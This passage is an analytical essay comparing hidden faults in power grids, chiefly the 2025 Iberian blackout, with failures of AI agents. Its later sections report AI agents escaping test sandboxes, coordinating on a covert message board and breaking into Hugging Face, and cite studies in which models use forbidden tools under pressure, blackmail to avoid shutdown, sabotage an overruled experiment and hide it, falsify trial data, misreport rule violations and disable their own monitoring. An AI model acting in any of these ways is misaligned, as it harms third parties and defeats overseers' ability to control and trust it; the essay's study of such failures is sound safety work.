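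The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) started from recorded runs. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 runs from seven agent frameworks into 14 failure modes, which fall under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking results. Wu points out that most MAST failures are visible in the record as an unfinished task or a wrong answer.

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, came closer to measuring dormant defects. They had seven agent frameworks write or repair code in 1,030 runs, then looked for security flaws in code that passed its functional tests. An automatic scan picked out suspicious cases, and manual review confirmed 170, or 16.5% of the runs. In nearly half of these, the agent had left out a necessary protection. One repair added a length check but kept the unsafe command it was supposed to remove,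 and it passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

These defects meet the first two parts of the test, and a hostile input could cause them to meet the third. But the 16.5% figure is weak evidence about current agents, because every framework used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The scan may also have missed flaws, since the reviewers examined only the cases it flagged.

None of this work establishes which faults are the most dangerous. The 145 developers whom Shah and colleagues surveyed rated the fault types 3.97 out of 5 on average for relevance to their own experience, not for severity. Syed and colleagues do grade severity, giving "critical" to an agent that sends spam to increase its email responses, for example, and "high" to one that marks an unsolved task as complete. They describe these grades as their own illustrative judgments, without empirical validation.

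Frequency is just as uncertain. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) decline to calculate rates from published AI incidents because the reports rarely record how much the systems were used. Without that information, readers can't distinguish ten incidents in a thousand tool calls from ten in a billion.

### Accidents in which no part is defective

The four-part test starts from a defect, and two prominent accident theorists have questioned that starting point. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied complex systems that are tightly coupled, so that a change in one part quickly affects others. He argues in *Accidents, Normal* that small failures in such systems will sometimes combine in ways nobody anticipated and defeat the safeguards. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant involved four failures. Three had happened before, and any of the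 four would have been easy to handle alone.

"Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, said in remarks reported by the trade magazine Control. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) distinguishes the accidents Perrow describes, which begin with failures, from others that happen when working components interact in unsafe ways.

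The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a standard example. Engineers knew that the sensors in its legs gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. According to *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), the software most likely treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 meters above the ground. The sensors behaved as expected, and the software did what its requirements called for.

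A similar accident happened with Wu's assistant. An agent finished a task and saved a note in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated it as an ordinary file, but the surrounding software also used it for control. Any text in the file triggered an instruction for the model to reply with a short code when nothing needed attention, and another component removed that code from outgoing messages. The user received no replies for 13 hours, although every component was working as designed.

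A defender of the four-part test could answer that these accidents did have a defect, in the requirements or the overall design. In the AWS outage, whether one finds a defect depends on where one looks. AWS calls the race condition a latent defect, while *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), a SiliconANGLE opinion article by the Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro, describes the same events as two systems that were each working correctly.

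The AWS case meets the first part of the test more clearly. AWS engineers had included a check to stop an old plan from replacing a newer one, but it did not work reliably, so the software failed to meet an existing requirement. Nobody had written a rule against agents using HEARTBEAT.md until after the accident. If a missing rule that nobody had thought of also counts as a defect, almost any accident will pass the first part of the test, and the test will no longer distinguish hidden failures from other accidents.

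Under the narrower reading, the test misses accidents in which every part meets its requirements. A team could inspect every agent, tool and safeguard, find nothing wrong, and still have an unsafe deployment. The test also checks for defects one at a time, so it can identify the four failures at Three Mile Island but not why they were dangerous together.

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) offers a way to look for these cases, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to advanced AI. Analysts consider whether each control action could lead to harm if it were missing, incorrect, badly timed or of the wrong duration. They do not need to assume that anything is broken. In the invoice example, considering timing leads analysts to a refusal that arrives after two seconds. STPA could find the hidden failure in the monitor as well as unsafe interactions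 between working parts, though it still depends on analysts thinking of the right scenario.

### Agents that repair systems

Some companies that run agents on their infrastructure may soon use agents to fix it too. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein responds to a proposal that agents handle operational problems first and call in a human only when they get stuck. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases. But to make repairs, the agents need permission to change live systems without asking.

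Hochstein worries that agents will try to fix an incident that is too complex for them and make it worse, and that people will become involved only after several attempts have failed. Those people would then have to understand the original problem and everything the agents had done, possibly while the agents were still making changes. Hochstein also cites the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as evidence that agents can pursue a goal in ways no human colleague would.

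This is a prediction, but there is some evidence for it from other kinds of automation. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) re-analyzes 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some, one automated system hid the misbehavior of another. Automation that compensated for a fault could also put the aircraft in an unusual state that was harder for the crew to recover from. The AWS outage had a milder version of the same problem, in which automatic health checks kept removing working equipment from service until engineers turned off the automatic response.

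The closest evidence from AI comes from Wu, who describes five successive "fixes" to a problem that required copying a single file. Wu attributes such episodes to how quickly an AI collaborator matches symptoms to plausible remedies. A person was supervising that work, whereas Hochstein's scenario does not assume supervision.

A repair agent, like a backup relay, may do little until something else goes wrong. If it cannot recognize when its repairs are failing, routine incidents may never reveal this, because its first attempt usually works. The weakness would then meet the four-part test, and the incident that exposed it would already be too difficult for the agent to handle.

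## How dormant faults combined in the 2025 Iberian blackout and the 2026 Hugging Face incident

The four-part test examines one defect at a time, but large failures usually involve several. Investigators have published enough evidence to trace how defects combined in two recent events. On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after generators disconnected one after another because the voltage was too high. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

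### Why losing generators raised the voltage

In the blackouts described so far, most of the damage spread through overloaded lines. In Iberia, many lines were lightly loaded, which contributed to the blackout.

Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Engineers measure it in megavars (MVAr). Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

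A transmission line supplies a roughly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. Suppose a line supplies 60 MVAr and absorbs 80 at full load, a net absorption of 20. At half the current it absorbs only a quarter as much, 20 MVAr, so it supplies a net 40 and pushes the voltage up.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) uses a ratio of about 0.2, at which a plant producing 100 MW absorbs 20 MVAr. If that plant trips, the voltage rises because the plant no longer absorbs the 20 MVAr and because the lines that carried its power are more lightly loaded. The higher voltage can then trip the next plant.

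### The sequence on April 28

Shortly after noon, the grid went through two periods of oscillation in power, voltage and frequency. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports to France and reconnecting lines in Spain, but these measures also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down.

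At 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and the voltage on the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid was below 420 kV. The remaining events leading to the blackout took less than 90 seconds. The times and amounts below come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and from *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

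| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units lose another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants at two substations near Badajoz trip, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
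| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses |

Albustami and Taha estimate that the 500 MW cut removed about 100 MVAr of absorption over 48 seconds. The Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr, all of which was lost at once.

Operators had to decide to switch on Spain's shunt reactors and then do it manually, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds.

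### A thin margin, and relays set inside it

Spanish rules allowed the 400-kV grid to reach 435 kV for short periods, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. The margin between the highest permitted grid voltage and the voltage above which generators could disconnect was therefore zero for some plants and 5 kV for others. Portugal's limit of 420 kV would have left a margin of 15 or 20 kV.

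Many plants lacked even this margin. The panel found some overvoltage relays set to trip below the required voltage, and others that tripped immediately when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. These settings favor dependability over security, as those terms are used for line relays. They make sense for an individual plant owner, because the relay protects the owner's equipment, while an unnecessary trip mostly harms others.

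Some relays also measured voltage at a different point from the one the grid operator was watching. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the transmission side was at 417.9 kV when the Granada transformer tripped. That is within the stricter limit used in Portugal. But the relay was on the other side of the transformer, where the normal voltage is 220 kV. A transformer's ratio can be adjusted, but the adjustment takes time. If the ratio was still set to deliver 220 kV from 380 kV when the transmission side rose to 417.9 kV, the relay's side would have reached 242 kV, 10% above normal, while the control room's reading was still acceptable.

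Anyone checking whether the grid was safe would have needed to know the voltage at each relay and the relay's threshold and delay. Albustami and Taha point out that standard real-time checks do not include the thresholds of relays inside plants.

### Why load shedding could not stop it

As generators disconnected, demand exceeded supply and the frequency fell. Spain and Portugal have automatic load shedding, which disconnects blocks of customers as the frequency falls below set levels. The panel found that the load shedding operated as designed.

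Load shedding was designed to correct only a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers also raises the voltage, because their equipment stops absorbing reactive power and the lines that served them carry less load. If load shedding removes 1,000 MW of demand and the higher voltage then trips 1,200 MW of generation, the shortage grows by 200 MW. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes this loop, in which shedding load raised the voltage, which tripped more generators and lowered the frequency further.

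Rooftop solar also made the scheme less effective. If a neighborhood uses 10 MW and its rooftop panels produce 6 MW, disconnecting it reduces demand on the grid by only 4 MW.

The load shedding scheme was not broken and would have passed any test against a simple loss of generation. Like the Mars lander's software, it met its requirements but faced a situation they did not cover. The panel recommended redesigning these schemes to handle fast voltage changes.

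### No single cause

The panel explicitly rejected any single cause. Besides badly set relays, it found that conventional power stations did not absorb as much reactive power as the rules required, with no financial penalty for falling short, and that renewable plants were not required to respond to voltage. Only about ten conventional plants were providing continuous voltage control that day, and few of them were in the south, where the voltage problem began.

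The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe. Correct relay settings would probably have kept some plants connected for longer. That alone may not have been enough, because the voltage later passed 435 kV, where some plants were allowed to disconnect.

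In October 2025 the panel could not explain what caused the two trips near Badajoz or most of the later ones, and Bialek still listed many causes as unknown in 2026. Nobody can therefore say how much of the 2,010 MW lost in the three main groups of trips was due to defective relays.

### Which of the Iberian weaknesses were hidden

All the main weaknesses existed before April 28, and the rising voltage triggered them. They differ in whether they were visible during normal operation, which is the second part of the test.

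| Weakness | Visible beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Relays set too low or without a delay | Mostly not, until the voltage near that plant rose |
| Rooftop solar that disconnects at high voltage | Mostly not, since grid operators had few measurements of it |
| Load shedding that raises the voltage | Not in operation, though an analysis could have found it |
| Small gap between permitted and disconnection voltage | Yes, in the regulations |
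| Renewable plants that do not respond to voltage | Yes, in the regulations |
| Manually switched reactors | Yes, as everyday practice |

Only the first three resemble the hidden failures found in relays, and the third does so only if a missing requirement counts as a defect. The others were design choices that anyone in the industry could have looked up, and they determined how far the effects of the hidden defects could spread.

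There had been some warning even about the relay settings. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US power research institute EPRI, describes persistent overvoltages in Spain and frequent disconnections by overvoltage protection before the blackout. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, and both have an interest in showing that Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, should have known. But the operator's own staff had similar information. Slides by EPRI (2025) cite a 2023 presentation in which a Red Eléctrica engineer counted the power plants that overvoltage protection had tripped.

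Red Eléctrica (REE) also reported that railway transformers had tripped earlier while the transmission voltage was within range. It suggested that their owner had adjusted them too slowly. The event had no major consequences at the time, but REE called it a possible prelude to what happened later at other substations.

The visibility of the weakness now matters in court as well as in engineering. The panel did not assign liability. Red Eléctrica says that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The association of large power companies accuses it of leaving a known weakness uncorrected after repeated alerts, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). In November 2026 the energy company Repsol sued Spanish power firms for €120 million over the blackout,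 according to Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026).

The restart exposed more dormant defects. Some power stations are supposed to be able to start without any supply from the grid, but operators had difficulty starting some of them. Attempts to rebuild the grid from within failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, which then had to wait for power from their neighbors. Telephone systems at some generators and local network companies also failed. These cases fit the four-part test better than the cascade does, because a station that can't start without grid power looks the same as one that can until there is a blackout. Spain's competition regulator warned in October 2026 that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

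### The conditions before the Hugging Face incident

The agents in the 2026 incident were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. For safety, it ran each agent in a separate environment that was supposed to have no contact with the other agents or the public internet.

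OpenAI described what followed in a technical report. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gave an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Their counts are approximate because they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and because OpenAI could redact non-public information.

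Before the incident began, the separate environments could all reach the same internal service, which supplied software packages, and many had used the same credential to do so. Wijk and colleagues note that the service was not designed to keep one user's activity apart from another's. It also contained vulnerabilities that its developer did not know about.

The test itself had a defect. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and at least some of these are probably impossible because the weakness the agent has to exploit cannot be exploited. The test's developers did not intend this. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so a given unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a given solved one.

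None of these conditions interfered with ordinary work. Agents installed packages, solved the tasks they could solve and failed the rest.

### Warnings in May, June and July

The events at Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13. OpenAI's account includes a series of earlier signs:

- On May 8, during a training run, an agent that could not complete its task tried to use the package service to reach the internet and failed.
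- On May 12 and 13, agents began leaving one another notes on the service, asking for files they could not get.
- Around May 26, agents reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed this and saw an agent using the improvised message board.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
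- On July 4, heavy activity by agents made the service unavailable. The next day responders found signs that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it.

OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and removed the shared credential. It resumed the tests on July 7. The incident response leads did not yet understand that agents had been communicating with each other, or why it mattered. Early on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again.

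That evening one agent started a new message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the attack. But Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, and over 90% of them quickly took part.

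### Who noticed, and how long tracing took

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company then had AI agents analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, which it says would usually take days. The company could tell that an autonomous system was responsible, but not which model the system used or who was running it.

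On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, an OpenAI security tool raised an alert about the package service, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after that. They made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20, when credentials found in the agents' files matched the ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

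OpenAI traced the attack within about a day of the alert, but this was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems and four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Part of the delay came from the evidence being split between the two companies. Hugging Face had a record of what the attackers did but could not identify them, while OpenAI had records of its agents' activity but was not looking for a link to Hugging Face. Staff at the two companies found the match the same day they compared their records.

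A transmission company would rarely face this problem because a relay has a fixed location and an owner, whereas an agent can act through other organizations' systems, and its owner may be the last to learn of the damage. This comparison is an inference from a single incident, though a well-documented one.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

The Hugging Face incident easily meets the first part of the four-part test, because the shared service, its vulnerabilities and the impossible tasks all existed before July 8. It meets the fourth part in two ways, because the agents acted wrongly and a necessary action (stopping the run) did not happen on June 27.

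Most of the case fails on the second part. The vulnerability that agents used after the rebuild was hidden, since neither OpenAI nor the developer knew of it. But by June 27 responders had found that agents had been exchanging messages through the service for eight weeks, and had seen that agents would go outside their environments. Only the specific route was still hidden, because it was already on record that agents would look for one.

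OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response, but says this is clearer in hindsight. That is partly fair. ExploitGym exists to make agents behave like attackers, so an alert about attack-like behavior during a run stands out less than it would on an accounting system. The reports also do not establish how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. The administrator-level compromise in July is harder to excuse. Responders treated it as serious and fixed what they found, but the tests resumed two days later with the impossible tasks still included and a shared service still reachable.

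Spain had warnings too, so the two cases differ in degree. The Spanish warnings were many separate trips over several years at plants with different owners, and each one looked like a local problem. OpenAI had records of the same kind of agents misusing the same service within a few weeks, and one person with all the records could have connected them.

The distinction affects what would have helped. Finding a wrong relay threshold that has never mattered requires testing the relay or checking its settings. On June 27, the staff already had the useful evidence, so another test would have added little. They needed a rule for when to stop a run, and someone with the authority to apply it. OpenAI has since set such rules, along with its later containment measures. The expert panel similarly recommended that operators on European grids investigate every unexpected generator trip in normal operation,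 including those that cause no trouble.

Calling both kinds of failure "hidden" would obscure this. It would also be convenient for whoever ignored the warnings.

### Exposure by chance and exposure by search

On a grid, the event that exposes a defect, such as a fallen tree or a hot afternoon, usually has no connection to the state of the relays nearby. In the Hugging Face incident, agents inside the system were given an impossible task, and they exposed the weaknesses by searching for defects that would let them get a passing score another way.

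Suppose an accident requires two defects, and each has a 1% chance of being exposed on any given day.

1. If the exposures are independent and random, and each one passes within the day, both have to occur on the same day. The chance is 1 in 10,000, so the average wait is about 27 years.
2. If an agent is searching, it can find one defect, keep what it has learned and go on looking for the other. The average wait falls to about 150 days.
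3. If 100 agents are searching independently and share what they find, the chance that at least one finds a given defect on a given day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The average wait for both is two days.

The numbers are invented, and real agents' searches are not independent of one another, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the numbers. Redundant safeguards on a grid work largely because random events seldom defeat two of them at once, and an agent that keeps its partial successes removes much of that protection.

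A relay defect with a small region of vulnerability may do no harm for years, but an equally narrow software weakness has no such protection against an agent that tries one approach after another. Past exposures are also an unreliable guide to future ones, because a more capable model or a longer time limit changes the rate of exposure. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the message board.

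For the same reason, repairs are less reliable in agent deployments than on a grid, where replacing a faulty relay does not cause trees to fall on a different line. After OpenAI closed the route that agents had been using, the agents found another within two days of the rebuild.

In the Iberian blackout, rising voltage across southern Spain stressed thousands of relays at once, and the most sensitive ones tripped first wherever they were. A widespread disturbance can therefore expose weak points almost as thoroughly as a deliberate search. But an agent that is searching can also use what it found the day before and try again in a different way, and cascade models for grids include nothing that does this.

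Search leaves behind failed attempts that can warn defenders, whereas a stuck relay timer gives no comparable sign. The agent that tried to reach the internet on May 8 failed, but its attempt showed, two months before the attack, what agents might do when a task was blocked.

These agents were also far from typical. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, one of the two models involved was an unusually persistent research prototype, and the usual safeguards were off. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software from its ordinary products. An agent that pays invoices may never search for anything except invoices, so the assumption in grid protection that dormant faults are exposed by chance could be close to right for that kind of deployment.

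## What pressure brings out in AI agents

Stress on a grid usually means heavy load, which can make a relay with too long a reach trip a healthy line. In the Hugging Face incident, agents looked for weaknesses after they could not complete tasks, so a blocked task may affect some agents in a similar way. Several research groups have tested this by deliberately putting agents under pressure.

### Stress on the model and stress on the software

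Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, treat pressure as a property of the agent's situation, not a psychological state. It grows as the acceptable options run out and the cost of failure rises. For the company whose agents pay invoices, it could take these forms:

| Stress on the model | In the invoice system |
|---|---|
| A safe tool that keeps failing | The payment tool returns an error every time, but an emergency transfer that skips approval still works |
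| A deadline | A supplier will stop deliveries at five o'clock |
| A conflict between goals | The agent has to pay every bill today and pay none without a second signature |
| An impossible task | The only person who can sign is away until Monday |
| A threat of replacement | An email says that another system will take over if payments are late |
| An overlong context | The agent read the signature rule hundreds of steps ago |

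The company's quarter-end rush involved none of these. Each agent still handled one ordinary invoice at a time, while the monitor was overloaded. A faster monitor would solve that problem but would not stop an agent from choosing the emergency transfer.

Jiang and Tang used a travel-planning task to test some of the stresses on the model. Agents followed fewer of the rules when runs went past 50 steps or when tools became unreliable. In a second experiment, covering several kinds of task, the rules conflicted with the goal. For example, one agent had to get a traveler to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane, but no train arrived in time. Under high pressure, the share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71% to 55%, while its success at reaching the goal rose from 61% to 69%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

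### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) studied the failing tool in more detail. It used 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or extending its control). It ran each scenario under six types of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tests, all with simulated tools.

1. The agent receives a task and two tools that can complete it. Its instructions forbid one of them and describe the harm it would cause.
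2. The safe tool returns an error every time. The agent learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool, not in its request.
3. After 12 turns, or sooner if the agent gives up, it receives a message that raises the pressure. There can be 12 of these, and the senders range from automated notices to top executives.
4. The run ends when the agent uses the harmful tool or has resisted all 12 messages.

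The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model used the harmful tool. In the last column, the tool had a harmless-sounding name, but the agent received the same warnings about it.

| Model | Before any pressure message | With up to 12 messages | With messages and a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
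| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

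Gemini 2.0 Flash shows the closest thing to a hidden failure, since it rarely used the harmful tool until the messages began. Qwen 3 8B used it in more than half the scenarios without any message, so a brief trial would have revealed the problem. Even the first column includes some stress, because the safe tool was already failing.

The type of pressure made much less difference than the model. The average rate was 49.0% for financial losses, 48.2% for both weak oversight and scarce resources, 46.4% for deadlines, 45.3% for threats to the agent and 42.8% for offers of more power. Some models varied more. GPT-4o used the harmful tool in 55.2% of scenarios when the messages suggested nobody was watching, and in 35.7% when they threatened the agent.

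When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time. Asking a model about the rules is therefore a poor test of what it will do.

### More pressure or more chances

An agent that receives 12 messages gets 12 more chances to use the harmful tool, so the increase from 18.6% to 46.9% does not by itself show that stronger pressure is more dangerous.

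GPT-4o used it in 4.7% of scenarios before any message. If the chance had stayed at 4.7% through all 13 stages, the model would have used it in 1 − 0.953¹³, or 46.5%, of scenarios. The measured rate was 46.1%, so repetition alone could account for the whole increase. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39%, about half the measured 77.8%, so the messages probably did affect that model.

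The results for each stage give an estimate of how likely an agent was to fail at that stage if it had resisted until then. For GPT-4o, the chance was about 4% before any message, 11% after the first and 4% after the last. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rose from under 4% to 28% after the first and mildest message, then fell below 1% by the end. The runs that lasted that long were probably those in which the model was least likely to use the tool.

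Neither model became steadily more dangerous as the pressure increased. The first message had the clearest effect, and on average 58% of all failures had happened by the end of that stage. Sehwag and colleagues also plot failures against pressure level, but their curves are cumulative, so they would rise even if later messages had no effect. Sending some agents 12 neutral messages would help separate the effects of pressure from those of repetition.

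### Blackmail in 2025, and the training that followed

The best-known experiments on threats of replacement are Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests of 2025. In one, an agent with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Models from every major provider Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to cause harm. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time, according to a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

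Claude models no longer behave this way on that test. The Next Web (2026) reports that every one since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the original problem largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. A model could therefore behave well in chat but have a defect that appeared only when it acted as an agent.

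Several kinds of training reduced misbehavior in older Claude models. Averaged over three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on test-like examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much data. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

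Training on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A relay corrected only for the one simulated fault its inspector always uses would have the same problem. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on cases like the test, so their near-zero blackmail rates are weak evidence of a general improvement. In situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models.

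The zeros from later models are better evidence, since Anthropic did not train those models on test-like cases. Their training data may still have included accounts of the blackmail scenario, which became public in 2025. Kutasov and colleagues used older models for their experiments partly to rule this out.

### What newer models do

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for failures that the old tests would miss. In one scenario, an agent at a fictional AI lab had objected to an experiment, and the project lead had overruled it. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and concealed the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed an unauthorized action once. The other ten models never did, but many of them intervened openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the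 experiment without permission in 13 runs but told the team.

Twenty runs can show that a behavior recurs, but they are too few to rule it out. If a model shows no covert sabotage in 20 runs, its true rate in that scenario could still be as high as 16%, according to the study's method for calculating error margins. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario by testing it repeatedly on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that other models might fail in a different version.

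Performance targets are a more ordinary kind of pressure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a target only, or most easily, by breaking a rule. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. The model MiniMax-M2.7 changed the laboratory results of 25 others to make them eligible.

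Among the 12 models tested, the share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2%. The average was only modestly higher when the instructions insisted on the target (33.5%) than when they described it as desirable (29.2%). Every version had a target, so these figures don't show how much the target itself contributed.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, provide better evidence on impossible tasks because they ran the same tasks with and without pressure. The agent works for one of seven fictional organizations, and a rule prevents it from fully completing its assignment. For example, a payment needs two signatures and has one, and nobody can provide the other. The right response is to do what is allowed and report the rest. In half of the runs with a rule, the instructions told the agent not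 to stop until the task was done, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. These are the average violation rates for 12 open-weight models:

| Where the agent finds the rule | Without the push to finish | With the push to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Repetition does not explain the increase. When the software sent only an automated notice, without telling the agent to continue, violations did not change significantly in 23 of 24 comparisons. Half of the additional violations happened before the software had sent the agent back even once.

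The location of the rule affected violations more than pressure to finish did. Without pressure, moving the rule from the user's instructions to a document raised the violation rate by 27.5 percentage points. Pressure raised the rate for rules in documents by 11.4 points. In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, the rule had already appeared on the agent's screen. Models also differed greatly under pressure, with GLM 5.3 breaking 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b breaking 89.7%.

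Some agents then hid the violation by reporting that they had followed the rule. Gemma 4 26B did this in 12 of the 20 violations that Lee and colleagues examined. A manager who read only the final reports could take these runs as evidence that the agent works well under pressure.

The push to finish also increased the load on the surrounding software. The median number of tool calls per run rose from 22 to 41, so a monitor that checks every call would have had nearly twice as many to check in a typical run, while violations also became more common.

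### Whether the scenarios are too artificial

Few real deployments resemble PropensityBench, where the safe tool never starts working again and an agent that gives up just gets another message. Normally an agent can ask someone for help, try again the next day or leave the task unfinished. A high rate of harmful choices when agents have no other way to finish may therefore be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary work.

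But less extreme versions do occur. Tools fail for hours, and people who approve payments go on vacation. ExploitGym probably included some impossible tasks by accident. Unfinished-Bench is closer to office work, and its agents could always comply by stopping. Real agents have also weakened safeguards when no researcher had set up a dilemma. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

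Jiang and Tang argue that simulations understate the danger because nothing real is at stake. That is possible, but real consequences could also make an agent more cautious, and their experiments did not test which effect is stronger.

A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. In 12 of 20 runs of the AI lab scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. There were too few runs to show whether its suspicion affected its behavior.

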